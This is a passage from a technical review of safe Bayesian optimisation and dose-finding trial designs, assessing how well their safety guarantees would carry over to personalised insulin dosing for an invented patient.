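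SEEDA was much better than this algorithm at avoiding unsafe doses, and it recommended one of the two best doses in 94.6 per cent of trials. The comparison with the 3+3 design is less reliable. In the published table, 3+3 recommends one of the two unsafe doses in 68 per cent of trials, but under the standard rules it would do so in about 13 per cent.

### Whom each kind of set exposes to risk

Starting a trial with an optimistic set of doses assumed to be safe puts the earliest patients at risk of toxicity, while later patients benefit from what the trial learned. Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) say in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* that methods that start this way cannot be used in practice.

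With a cautious set, early patients instead get too little treatment, which also matters to people with advanced cancer. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, take this cautious approach to finding the best of several drugs. Each drug starts at a dose known to be safe, and their algorithm raises it only to levels it has verified. In the simplest version, side effects are proportional to the dose. If the side-effect limit is 10 and each milligram adds between 1.5 and 2.5, the next dose is 10/2.5 = 4 mg, although the true limit may be as high as 6.7 mg. Like SafeOpt, the algorithm guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every dose in the run is safe, provided the starting doses are safe.

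### SAFE-T and patients who differ

Chien and colleagues' algorithm, SAFE-T, also accounts for patients who react differently to the same dose. Women have more adverse drug effects than men, for example, and a trial with mostly male participants may settle on a dose that is too strong for women. SAFE-T fits one Gaussian process model for toxicity and another for efficacy, each with a separate curve for every subgroup. Data from one subgroup can inform the curves for others, but with the simulation settings the correlation between two groups' curves is initially only about 4 per cent, so SAFE-T learned about each group almost separately.

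A Gaussian process can predict any number, but a toxicity risk has to lie between 0 and 1. SAFE-T therefore models a hidden score $g$ and converts it into a risk with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. A dose passes if

$$\mu_g(d) + \nu\,\sigma_g(d) \le \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where τ is the toxicity limit and ν is the confidence multiplier. The first few patients get the lowest dose. After that, each subgroup moves up one level at a time as long as the next dose passes the test, and in a second stage SAFE-T looks for the most effective dose among those that pass. If no dose passes, patients get the lowest one, and the trial ends if this happens too often.

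The theorem guarantees that all allocated doses are safe with probability of approximately $1-\delta$ or more. Its proof divides $\delta$ by the number of patients after the initial group. This is enough because the theorem assumes that the true toxicity curves are drawn from the model's prior, so the model's probabilities are correct at every stage, however the doses were chosen. The guarantee does not cover a particular drug whose curve the prior describes badly.

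With 51 patients, three of them in the initial group, and δ at 5 per cent, the theorem requires ν to be about 3.1. The simulations used 0.2, so a dose could pass with a 42 per cent probability of being too toxic. EWOC's limit in the ceritinib trial was stricter.

Chien and colleagues tested this version on 18 invented scenarios with two subgroups, running 100 simulated trials for each. In 16 scenarios, SAFE-T gave the fewest unsafe doses, or about as few as the best of the other methods, which were 3+3, the CRM and an earlier bandit algorithm. 3+3 was safer in some scenarios, but often because it stopped too early to find a good dose. In another test, SAFE-T could choose from a continuous range of doses, and in two of the four scenarios at least one subgroup received unsafe doses more than 20 per cent of the time. These results are useful evidence about a design with a small margin, but the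 trials did not test the design in the theorem.

### A design based on level sets

Seno, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation*, aim to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) by dividing the doses into a set $L$, where toxicity is at most a threshold θ, and a set $H$, where it is higher. The MTD is the boundary between the two sets.

They prove that a basic version of the algorithm finishes after a limited number of patients. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no dose in $L$ at the end of the trial has a toxicity more than ξ above the limit, and no dose in $H$ has a toxicity more than ξ below it. This guarantee about the final labels does not protect patients during the trial, because the basic algorithm tests whichever dose is hardest to classify, even if nobody has taken a similar dose. The bound on the number of patients is also too large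 to be practical, at more than a thousand for ξ of 10 percentage points and δ of 5 per cent.

The version meant for real trials adds safeguards that the theorem does not cover. The dose can rise by only one level at a time, and a dose is inadmissible if the probability that it is too toxic exceeds 90 per cent. If that probability reaches 50 per cent for the lowest dose, only that dose remains available. Like SEEDA's, the set of admissible doses is optimistic, since it excludes a dose only on strong evidence against it.

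Most of the protection comes from the acquisition rule. If $p(d)$ is the probability that dose $d$ is in $L$, the next dose is the admissible one with the highest value of

$$p(d)^r \min\big(p(d),\, 1-p(d)\big)$$

With $r = 0$, doses with $p$ of 0.6 and 0.4 both score 0.4. With $r = 1$, the safer dose scores 0.24 and the other 0.16.

Seno and colleagues simulated 2,000 trials in each of 20 scenarios, with up to 36 patients per trial. They compared their design with the CRM, BOIN and an earlier Gaussian process design. BOIN raises or lowers the dose according to the reaction rate at the current dose, while the earlier Gaussian process design is meant to find the dose closest to the target toxicity. The table shows their results averaged over the 16 scenarios in which an overdose was possible.

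| Design | Patients given a dose above the MTD | Trials that chose the correct dose |
|---|---|---|
| Level sets, $r = 1$ | 22% | 57% |
| Level sets, $r = 0$ | 28% | 53% |
| Earlier Gaussian process design | 24% | 55% |
| BOIN | 24% | 47% |
| CRM | 32% | 51% |

The more cautious setting, $r = 1$, also improved accuracy on average. But when the MTD was one of the two highest doses, fewer patients received it during the trial. Even with the best design, more than one patient in five received an overdose.

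Designs with explicit limits are easier to compare if we state the highest probability each one allows, according to its model, of a dose breaking the safety limit. A negative multiplier means the set is optimistic.

| Method | Highest permitted probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-T, theorem with δ = 5% | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| Insulin examples with β = 2 | 2.3% | 2 |
| EWOC, ceritinib trial | 25% | 0.67 |
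| SAFE-T, simulations | 42% | 0.2 |
| EWOC, end of the R115777 trial | 50% | 0 |
| Level sets, practical version | 90% | −1.3 |

### From a group of patients to one person

EWOC's main idea applies directly to insulin. An algorithm can cap the probability that the next dose pushes glucose past a limit, and the cap can reflect how much worse low glucose is than high glucose. The rule against skipping dose levels could become a maximum dose increase from one meal to the next, which would help if the model's slope or kernel were wrong.

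The numbers used in these trials do not carry over to insulin dosing. A toxicity target of 30 per cent would mean that one person had hypoglycaemia after about 330 meals a year. SEEDA's first round would be even worse, because it would give the invented patient every whole number of units from 0 to 10, including 8 units, at which the patient's line is already below zero.

A toxicity result in an early drug trial also gives less information than a glucose reading. If three patients take a dose and none reacts, the true toxicity rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A yes-or-no record also doesn't show how close a patient came to harm. Glucose readings of 75 and 140 would both count as "no harm", but an insulin algorithm can lower the next dose after a reading of 75. The algorithm also gets its result within hours, instead of the weeks a drug trial takes.

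The deepest difference from insulin dosing is that a phase I trial treats variation between patients as chance, because it wants one dose for everybody. A dose that harms a third of patients might harm the same third every time they take it and never harm the others. Tighiouart and Rogatko call a single MTD for the whole population a key assumption. They describe a trial that ignored an important predictor of toxicity, which left many patients with severe side effects and others on doses that were too low. Their extension of EWOC adjusts the MTD for patient characteristics known beforehand, much as an insulin algorithm adjusts for meal size and current glucose.

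*Retrospective analysis of a fatal dose-finding trial* (2020) models a separate maximum tolerated dose for each patient. It applies this model to a trial of the experimental drug AFM11 in which the seventeenth patient died. Using only data from the first five groups, the model estimated that each patient in the sixth group had a more than 16 per cent risk of a fatal reaction, even at the starting dose. Most phase I trials could not measure a personal limit, because each patient contributes little more than one result. Someone who takes insulin at every meal supplies about a thousand results a year, so an algorithm can estimate that person's limit directly, but the same person also bears the risk of every dose it tries.

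## When the confidence bounds are wrong

The safety proofs for SafeOpt, ESCADA, and Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's barrier method assume that the patient's true response lies inside the confidence bounds. This is very likely if the width of the bounds is set with the multiplier from the proofs and the designer's inputs are right. But most programs use a smaller multiplier, and nobody knows how to obtain one of the inputs, the limit on the RKHS norm.

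### Why programs use a constant multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no earlier SafeOpt-type program whose confidence bounds used a proved multiplier for the standard deviation. They list papers that set it to 2, 3 or 4, and ESCADA's code used about 3.2. A margin of two standard deviations gives 95 per cent coverage only for a single prediction.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest two reasons for the habit. The older formula contains very large constants, and the newer one, by Chowdhury and Gopalan, can be hard to evaluate.

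ESCADA's theorem uses the older formula, $\sqrt{2L^2 + 300\,\gamma_n \ln^3(n/\delta)}$, which already ruled out any new dose for the invented patient. At the 15th dose, with γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, it gives a multiplier of about 528 standard deviations unless $L$ is very large. The multiplier also grows with the number of meals. With a noise of 10 mg/dL and γ held at 5, the patient would need almost 170,000 meals at one dose, or about 150 years at three meals a day, before the interval for that dose fitted between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

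At the same values, with a norm limit of 2, Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives

$$2 + \sqrt{2(5 + 1 + \ln 20)} \approx 6.2$$

This is about 85 times smaller. If the invented patient has taken 4 units at 15 meals, the interval at that dose runs from 129 to 161 mg/dL. Combined with a slope limit of 50 mg/dL per unit, this interval certifies larger doses up to about 5.2 units, including the ideal dose of 4.81.

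The large constants are therefore no longer a good reason to use 2. Nor is the difficulty of evaluating γ, because a program can compute a similar multiplier from the doses tried. Fiedler and colleagues trace the best such formula to a 2013 doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, which machine-learning researchers have seldom used. The remaining reason is that all these formulas require the norm.

A designer might instead tune the constant by experiment. This can be acceptable in robotics if a crash only spoils a trial. With a patient, the safety limits apply from the first dose, so there is no tuning phase. Tuning on simulated patients avoids the danger, but whether the constant suits a real patient then depends on how closely the simulator resembles that patient.

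### Experiments with SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a multiplier of 2 fails. They generated 100 random curves with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 readings from each. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set. On average, a curve left its confidence interval at one or more points in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the failure rate must have varied widely from curve to curve.

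A wrong confidence interval does harm only if the algorithm acts on it, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt. They set the safety limit slightly below the average height of a curve and gave SafeOpt a slope limit 10 per cent above the curve's steepest slope. SafeOpt started from a random safe point, and they repeated the run 10,000 times with fresh noise. On one curve, the multiplier of 2 led to unsafe trials in 2,862 runs. With a valid multiplier and the true norm of 10, no run had an unsafe trial. When they gave SafeOpt a norm of 2.5 instead, it broke the limit in 1,338 runs, or 13 per cent, although δ was 1 per cent.

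That curve was the worst of the 100. The results for all 100 are less alarming on average, and they also show how much staying safe limited performance. In the last column, 100 per cent means that SafeOpt found the highest point of the curve, and 0 means that it got no higher than the safety limit.

| Setting | Runs with a violation, all curves | Runs with a violation, worst curve | Runs that never started | Final result |
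|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Norm set to 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Norm set to 10, correct | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Norm set to 20, too high | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |

With the norm set too low, the average failure rate was still under the guaranteed 1 per cent. But the theorem's guarantee applies to every curve, and a patient has only one response curve. A clinic that tested such an algorithm on 100 people and reported the average could miss that one of them was in danger on most days. The five lows in Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's three-week simulation fit this pattern, since all of them occurred in two of the ten patients.

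The rates do not apply to insulin dosing because the random curves rise and fall many times, whereas glucose falls steadily as the dose increases, which is much easier to model. The experiment shows that a constant multiplier can fail badly even when the kernel is right, but it does not show that this usually happens.

A wrong kernel can cause violations even if the norm is right. Fiedler and colleagues gave the model a length scale four times too long, so it treated distant points as more alike than they were. Violations returned at a rate far above 1 per cent, although the paper's two figures are inconsistent. It reports violations in 12.6 per cent of all runs, but only 9.4 per cent for the worst curve.

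### Why clinical knowledge does not supply the norm

A function in an RKHS is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, each centred on some point $x_i$, or a limit of such sums. If the weights are $\alpha_i$, the norm follows from

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,k(x_i, x_j)$$

A clinician can estimate how much glucose falls per unit of insulin but cannot observe these weights. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known alternative expressions for the norm and found none that turns ordinary prior knowledge into an upper limit. Some describe the norm as a kind of energy that grows with rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but gives no number. Others use the function's exact values at many points and in general give only a lower limit on the norm.

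The invented patient shows why this is not enough. Suppose the true response is 20 mg/dL above the calculator's line at 4 units and 20 mg/dL below it at 5 units. With the kernel from the earlier examples, the difference between the response and the line then has a norm of at least 1.1. If the same change happens over half a unit, the norm is at least 2.1, and over a quarter of a unit, it is at least 4.0. Justifying the limit of 2 used in the examples would therefore require ruling out fairly small wiggles between neighbouring doses, which is hard when each reading has a noise of 10 mg/dL and few patients compare doses a quarter of a unit apart.

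The norm also depends on the kernel. If similarity falls off over four units instead of one, the change between 4 and 5 units alone requires a norm of at least 4.0. Knowing the slope of the response isn't enough to bound the norm either. A response 20 mg/dL above the calculator's line at every dose has the same slope as the line, but under the example's kernel the norm of this constant difference is infinite. No clinical measurement could distinguish it from extremely close curves with finite norms.

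The obvious precaution is to assume a very large norm. The next table shows how this affects the invented patient, who keeps taking 4 units, when δ is 1 per cent.

| Assumed norm limit | Multiplier after four meals | Interval at 4 units (mg/dL) | Meals before the interval fits between 70 and 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 116 to 174 | 3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 106 to 184 | 6 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 76 to 214 | 17 |
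| 50 | 53.9 | −122 to 412 | 242 |

Until the confidence interval fits within the glucose limits, the algorithm can only repeat its seed dose. A lower limit alone is easier to satisfy, since a norm limit of 10 puts the lower bound above 70 after four meals. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which SafeOpt could not try anything because the guessed norm was five times too large. Since nobody knows the true norm, nobody can detect an error of that size in either direction.

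### Limits on slope and noise instead of a norm

Fiedler and colleagues' own answer is LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety test. After a dose $d_n$ and a reading $y_n$, it adds every dose $d'$ that satisfies

$$y_n - E - L\,|d_n - d'| \ge 70$$

$E$ is a limit on the size of the noise. If no reading is off by more than $E$, true glucose at $d_n$ is at least $y_n - E$. If the slope limit is also right, glucose at $d'$ is at least 70. Under these two assumptions and with a safe seed, no unsafe dose can enter the set, so the guarantee has no failure probability.

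The Gaussian process still helps choose among the safe doses, so a poor kernel or multiplier can waste meals but cannot make the set unsafe. A designer can also adjust the multiplier during treatment. In the experiments on the 100 curves, LoSBO failed to start in 0.018 per cent of runs. It had no violations and a final result of 90.9 per cent, which was better than every SafeOpt setting in the table.

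Those tests favoured LoSBO in some ways. It received valid limits on slope and noise, so the absence of violations only confirms the proof. The starting points were also at least $E$ above the safety limit, which helps explain why nearly every run began exploring. Fiedler and colleagues did not prove that LoSBO finds the best safe option, and they suspect that it explores too little in some unusual cases, though they saw no such cases.

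For insulin, the noise limit is the harder of the two assumptions to satisfy, because normally distributed noise has no maximum. With a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, $E$ = 30 and three meals a day, about three readings a year would break the limit. Readings would almost never break a limit of $E$ = 50, but if there were also an upper glucose limit, only readings between 120 and 130 mg/dL could be used to certify anything.

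Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$ to avoid false alarms, in which a safe dose near the limit gives a reading that looks unsafe. If $E$ were doubled from 30 to 60, no reading could satisfy both glucose limits. A program that assumes more insulin lowers glucose could avoid part of this problem by checking larger doses against the lower limit only.

LoSBO also uses each reading separately, so repeated readings do not average out their errors. The set keeps every dose that the most favourable reading allowed. If $E$ is 30 and the slope limit is 50, a single reading 40 mg/dL too high at 5.3 units would add doses up to 5.96 units. At 5.96 units, the invented patient's glucose would be about 67 mg/dL.

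When meals vary, LoSBO needs further limits. To use a reading from a 40 g meal for a 45 g meal, it would need to know how fast glucose can rise per gram of carbohydrate and how strongly the reading depends on the glucose level before eating. Clinics estimate the ratio of carbohydrate to insulin, so clinicians have at least some basis for discussing these numbers. Each extra limit shrinks the safe set for a new meal.

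### Norms estimated from data

Other researchers keep the norm and try to estimate it. The norm of the model's own prediction curve tends to be too low, especially with few readings. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, therefore generate many random functions that fit the readings so far but differ elsewhere. They average the norms of these functions and add a margin for the limited number of samples. A small neural network supplies a first estimate, which the algorithm accepts only if it is at least as large as the average plus the margin.

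In an example with a true norm of 1, the estimate had to be at least 5.7 with five readings, 3.0 with 20 and 1.7 with 50. The method therefore overestimates the norm most at the start, when a patient has few readings and an overestimate does the most to stop exploration.

The guarantee assumes that the random functions have, on average, a norm at least as large as the true function's. This assumption is more likely to fail when the response is very irregular, there are few readings, or the random weights have a narrow range. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate it. They prove that the norm estimate is probably large enough, but leave a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work.

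The 2025 paper supplies that proof. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions in the tests, discards some with the largest norms, and uses the largest norm that remains. If the true norm is $\|f\|$ and the estimate is $B_t$, the theorem says that

$$P\big(B_t \ge \|f\| \ \text{ in all rounds}\big) \ge 1-\gamma$$

with a confidence of $1-\kappa$. In this formula γ is the permitted failure rate of the norm estimate, not the information term in the multiplier, and κ covers the chance of an unlucky set of random functions. The probability that every trial is safe is then at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$.

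In tests, Tokmak and colleagues set γ to 10 per cent and δ to 1 per cent, so the guarantee holds for a whole run with a probability of only about 89 per cent. The norm estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions, well within the permitted rate. Reducing γ to 0.1 per cent would take at least about 6,600 random functions. These are easy to generate, but the estimate would then be close to the largest norm among them, and the multiplier would grow.

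A more basic difficulty is the assumption that the true function and the random ones come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function and essentially puts them in a Bayesian setting. The designer no longer has to guess a single number but must still choose how to generate the functions. In the tests, the weights were random numbers between −1 and 1, which have no obvious connection to how a person responds to insulin. A clinic might instead generate functions from other patients' records. The guarantee would then cover a patient drawn at random from that population, but would mean little for someone known to be unusual.

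The paper also estimates separate norms for small regions around the points tried. A function's norm on part of its range is never larger than its norm on the whole, so local norms allow narrower intervals. In insulin dosing, the algorithm would not have to allow for the response at 10 units while learning about 4 and 5. With local norms, the algorithm had no violations in six simulated control tasks or in 30 trials on a real pendulum. SafeOpt with a norm that was too small had frequent violations in the simulated tasks. These results are encouraging for robots, whose designers can generate plenty of similar systems, but the experiments did not test the assumption for patients.

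### Bounds for other kinds of noise

The proved multipliers also need the noise to have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* removes this condition. In every round, its algorithm draws many random errors from a model of the noise and takes the largest one as the limit for that round. The multiplier becomes

$$\beta_t = B + \sqrt{\lambda/\eta}\ \sqrt{\bar\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\epsilon_t^2}$$

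where $\bar\epsilon_i$ is the noise limit in round $i$, $\eta$ is the noise setting in the Gaussian process and λ is a number below 1 that depends on where the trials were. The noise may have occasional very large errors, and it may depend on the dose.

This generality makes the bound wider. The formula adds up the worst cases, whereas the usual bound relies on random errors cancelling out. For the invented patient, with the paper's settings, the largest error drawn is typically a little under three standard deviations, or about 28 mg/dL. As the patient repeats a dose, the standard deviation shrinks, but the multiplier grows at the same rate. The margin therefore never falls below about 28 mg/dL, and the safe set can't include doses that take glucose below about 98 mg/dL. The ideal dose, which leaves glucose at 112.5 mg/dL, is still within reach.

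The method also needs a noise model to sample from, and the norm must still be known. In the paper's example with heavy-tailed noise, the usual bounds led to an unsafe trial and the new ones did not, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The usual method was set to assume a noise level of 0.00001, while the actual standard deviation halfway along the range is about 0.11. Any method would be overconfident if its assumed noise level were 10,000 times too small, whatever the shape of the tails.

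### Is a slope limit easier to defend for insulin?

Tokmak and colleagues criticize LoSBO on the grounds that estimating a slope limit is about as hard as estimating a norm. That may be true for an unfamiliar machine, but insulin researchers already have the physical knowledge and detailed simulations that Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest using to set the limit. They also have the correction factors that clinics already estimate.

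A wrong slope limit is still dangerous. After four meals at 4 units, the invented patient's interval at that dose is 135 to 155 mg/dL, and the true slope is 40. The table gives the largest dose the algorithm would certify under each slope limit if it checks larger doses against only the lower glucose limit.

| Slope limit (mg/dL per unit) | Largest certified dose (units) | True glucose at that dose (mg/dL) |
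|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.17 | 58 |
| 40 | 5.63 | 80 |
| 50 | 5.30 | 93 |
| 80 | 4.81 | 112.5 |
| 170 | 4.38 | 130 |

With a slope limit of 30, the algorithm certifies 6.17 units, and glucose falls to about 58. Every confidence interval in this example is valid, so a better multiplier would not correct the mistake. One such meal might not reveal the mistake, because a reading of 58 could come from a true glucose of 70 and an ordinary error of 12. With β = 2, it would take about four such meals for the interval at 6.17 units to fall entirely below 70 and contradict the slope limit.

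A limit that is too high does much less harm. At 80, twice the true slope, the algorithm still certifies the ideal dose straight away. But it is hard to find one value that suits everybody. The 1700 rule gives a correction factor of 30 for someone who takes 57 units a day and 170 for a small child who takes 10. With a limit of 170, the invented adult could at first raise the dose by less than 0.4 units, while a limit of 50 could endanger the child. The limit has to be set for each person, with a generous allowance for error.

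The correction factor is also not quite the slope that the proof needs, because it describes the full effect of a unit of insulin over several hours. A reading at 150 minutes, as in ESCADA, comes before the insulin has finished acting, so the correction factor probably overstates the slope, which is the safer error. The overstatement is probably smaller for the lowest reading over six hours, which includes more of the effect. If insulin acts more strongly once glucose is low, as the 2013 version of the Padova simulator assumes, the response may be steepest near 70 mg/dL. A factor estimated from corrections of high glucose could then be too small there, where the algorithm relies on it.

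Fiedler and colleagues warn against estimating the slope limit during the search, because the trials needed for the estimate must already be safe. Insulin dosing has an advantage here because many patients have months of recorded doses and glucose readings before any algorithm starts. Those records could show that a limit is clearly too low, but they cannot prove that a higher one is high enough.

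A program could require a dose to pass both the slope test and the test of its own confidence bounds. SafeOpt's modified rule accepts a dose that passes either test, so a mistake in one is enough to admit an unsafe dose. In the example with the slope limit of 30, requiring both tests with β = 2 would limit the dose to about 4.7 units instead of 6.17. As long as the interval at 4 units is valid, a dose that passes both tests is safe if either the slope limit or the dose's own interval is right. But the safe set would grow more slowly, and the patient would spend more meals above the target.

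## When the patient or the measurements depart from the model

A dose that passes both the slope test and the confidence test can still be dangerous, because both tests rely on the same seed, meal records and glucose readings, and both assume that the patient still responds to insulin as before. The safety proofs assume that all of this is correct, so a valid multiplier does not correct an error in any of it.

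### Starting from an unsafe dose

Suppose the seed for the invented patient's 40 g meal is 6 units, which leaves glucose at 65 mg/dL. A first reading of 65 gives an interval of about 45 to 85. ESCADA's expansion rule requires a lower bound of at least 70 at some dose already in the set, so ESCADA cannot use 6 units to certify any other dose, even a smaller one. As long as the bounds are valid, the same is true of every unsafe seed, and an algorithm with no other seed would repeat the unsafe dose at every meal.

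Yet ESCADA usually recovered. The untuned calculator caused lows in about 55 of the 900 combinations of patient and meal, while ESCADA caused about 42 lows in all its 13,500 doses. If ESCADA had given every unsafe seed even once, it would have caused at least as many lows as the calculator. It therefore seems to have moved away from some bad seeds before it had a reading, perhaps by using its starting guess to certify nearby doses as safe. This worked in the simulator, but Demirel and colleagues give no proof that covers it.

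A designer could prevent repeated lows by also assuming a minimum effect of insulin. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by at least 20 and at most 50 mg/dL, the single reading at 6 units is enough to certify doses from 4.1 to 4.75 units as safe, and the patient would have only one low.

Rules of thumb are an uncertain source of starting doses for safe exploration. *Beyond Glycated Hemoglobin*, a study of adults with type 1 diabetes, compared carbohydrate ratios calculated for each person and meal with those from two common rules, which divide 500 or 450 by the daily insulin dose. The ratios differed substantially, but the comparison was exploratory and did not show which were better.

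When Demirel and colleagues raised the glucose target for simulated children from 112.5 to 125 mg/dL, the share of the untuned calculator's seed doses that caused hypoglycaemia fell from 18.4 to 10.1 per cent. But the share that caused hyperglycaemia rose from 14.0 to 27.2 per cent.

### Wrong carbohydrate counts

The safe set depends on the meal size that the patient enters. If the invented patient enters 40 g for a meal that contains 32 g, the certified 5.3 units leave glucose at 61 mg/dL instead of 93. This can happen even when the algorithm's bounds for a 40 g meal are correct, because those bounds don't apply to a 32 g meal.

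Errors of this size are common. Cai and colleagues cite reports that most patients misestimate carbohydrates by 20 to 40 per cent. In *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals*, 19 people with type 1 diabetes had an average error of 54.8 per cent, or 28 g. They underestimated about 60 per cent of the meals, which leads to high glucose, whereas overestimating causes low glucose.

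Clinics often regard an error of 10 g as acceptable. *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management* traces this to a study in which misjudging a 60 g meal by 10 g made no difference to glucose afterwards, and *Nutrition education to type 1 diabetes patients* cites another in which errors of 20 g did make control worse. The invented patient fits this pattern at the ideal dose of 4.81 units. An error of 10 g leaves glucose at 72.5 or 152.5, both in range, and an error of 20 g leaves it at 32.5 or 192.5, both outside it. But at 5.3 units, overestimating the meal by 10 g brings glucose down to 53. The 10 g tolerance only works for doses that aim well inside the range, so it doesn't cover an algorithm that tests doses at the edge of its safe set.

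Counting errors also affect what the algorithm learns. Always entering 40 g for a 32 g meal does little harm, because the algorithm learns the right dose for that entry. Random errors do more harm. If the true content behind a 40 g entry varies with a standard deviation of 8 g, this adds variation in glucose with a standard deviation of 32 mg/dL, raising the total from 10 to about 34 mg/dL. The patient would then need about 45 meals at one dose, instead of four, to estimate the average response to within 10 mg/dL. Even then, a dose of 5.3 units would cause hypoglycaemia after about one meal in four.

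According to *Nutrition education to type 1 diabetes patients*, people tend to overestimate the carbohydrates in small meals and underestimate those in large ones. If a person enters roughly 40 g for both 30 g and 50 g meals, the algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

One cautious response is to treat each entry as a range and certify a dose only if it is safe for every meal in that range. For an entry of 40 g, give or take 20 per cent, glucose after 4 units could be anywhere from 103 to 187 mg/dL. The slope rule then certifies no dose if both glucose limits apply, but certifies doses up to about 4.7 units if only the lower limit does.

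Better counts would avoid this loss, and researchers have tested several ways to get them:

- A phone system that estimates carbohydrate from photographs, in the study with 19 participants, cut the average error from 54.8 to 26.2 per cent.
- *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* found ChatGPT's counts equivalent to clinicians' within 5 per cent. The chatbots worked from precise written descriptions of the meals, which few patients would type before eating.
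- Teaching helps with the counting itself. In a randomised trial in type 2 diabetes, *Effects of basic carbohydrate counting versus standard dietary care for glycaemic control*, the median error fell by 71 per cent with training and by 36 per cent with standard care. The other secondary outcomes, including time in range, did not differ between the groups.
- *In Silico Validation of Personalized Safe Intervals for Carbohydrate Counting Errors* calculates how large an error each person can tolerate. Over 450 simulated meals, errors within the personal limits did little harm, while time in range fell markedly when half the meals exceeded them.

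Some error in carbohydrate estimates is unavoidable, since nobody can know the exact carbohydrate content of a real meal. *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy* points out that even the reference values in studies of carbohydrate counting are usually experts' estimates.

An algorithm can also tolerate inaccurate carbohydrate counts if its glucose target is higher. Cai and colleagues tested their algorithm on ten simulated adults, with random errors of up to 30 per cent in the counts. Time in range was about 90 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for a bolus calculator with the correct settings, and most patients spent no time below 70 mg/dL. But the test of the new method lasted only two days, and both methods aimed for about 140 mg/dL a couple of hours after the meal, which leaves more room for error than a target of 112.5 mg/dL.

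### A response that changes

If the invented patient becomes slightly more sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers glucose by 44 mg/dL instead of 40, the certified 5.3 units leave glucose at 72 mg/dL. If each unit lowers it by 50, the same dose leaves it at 40. The slope limit of 50 still holds in both cases, but the readings taken before the change no longer apply.

Recovery from an illness may be the most dangerous case. Suppose that during an infection each unit of insulin lowers glucose by only 30 mg/dL. The algorithm correctly learns that a 40 g meal now needs about 6.4 units. When the patient recovers, that dose leaves glucose at about 48 mg/dL, but it is still listed as safe if the algorithm never removes doses from its safe set.

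An ordinary Gaussian process gives a reading from last month the same weight as one from today. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* calls how to handle stale data the core question in optimisation over time. One approach is to make the correlation between readings fall as the time between them grows. If the model treats the patient's response two weeks ago as 90 per cent correlated with today's, the four old meals at 4 units leave a standard deviation of 18 mg/dL at that dose instead of 5. With β = 2 the interval is 109 to 181, so 4 units narrowly falls outside the safe set until the patient has newer readings.

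*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) analyses an optimistic algorithm with this kind of forgetting, which stops it from becoming permanently overconfident about any one option. The algorithm isn't a safety method. The analysis can use a constant multiplier because it doesn't require the bounds to hold in all rounds at once, but proofs of safety over a whole run do require this.

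Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, do prove safety for a changing function. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, adds one term to SafeOpt's slope test:

$$\ell_n(d) - L\,|d-d'| - L_t \ge 70$$

$L_t$ is the most that glucose at any fixed dose can change before the next round. In every round, the algorithm also widens each old interval by this amount on both sides before combining it with the new data. A dose that nobody has tested recently can therefore leave the set, and so can the seed.

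The proof requires a known bound $L_t$ on how much the patient's response can change from one meal to the next, in addition to the usual slope limit, norm limit, safe seed and well-behaved noise. If that bound is 5 mg/dL for the invented patient, the largest certified dose falls only from 5.3 to 5.2 units, and 4 units stays in the set for four more meals even if no new reading narrows its interval. But an infection or a long run could easily shift glucose by 50 mg/dL within a day. With $L_t = 50$, the upper bound at 4 units becomes 205, no dose passes both limits, and TVSafeOpt stops. A patient about to eat still needs insulin, so someone has to supply a fallback dose.

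Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated gas compressors. Its safe sets contained 73.9 per cent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's but covered 40 per cent less of the truly safe region, and its total regret was 74.9 per cent higher. They guarantee a near-optimal result only once the function stops changing, and a patient's response may never stay constant for long.

Another approach is to watch for a change and then restart from a backup setting. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that this worked well on a quadcopter, but Li and colleagues object that the restart may not trigger reliably. With insulin, the evidence of a change may also be the low blood glucose that the method is meant to prevent.

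In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026) study treatments that must not do much worse than standard care when the mix of patients changes, for example after a move to a hospital that serves older people. Their algorithm pauses and recalibrates if the change is sudden. If the change is gradual, it gives standard care at every other step to keep its comparison data current. A similar routine for one person would use the clinic's calculator for every second meal, which would halve the exploration but be easy to explain to the patient.

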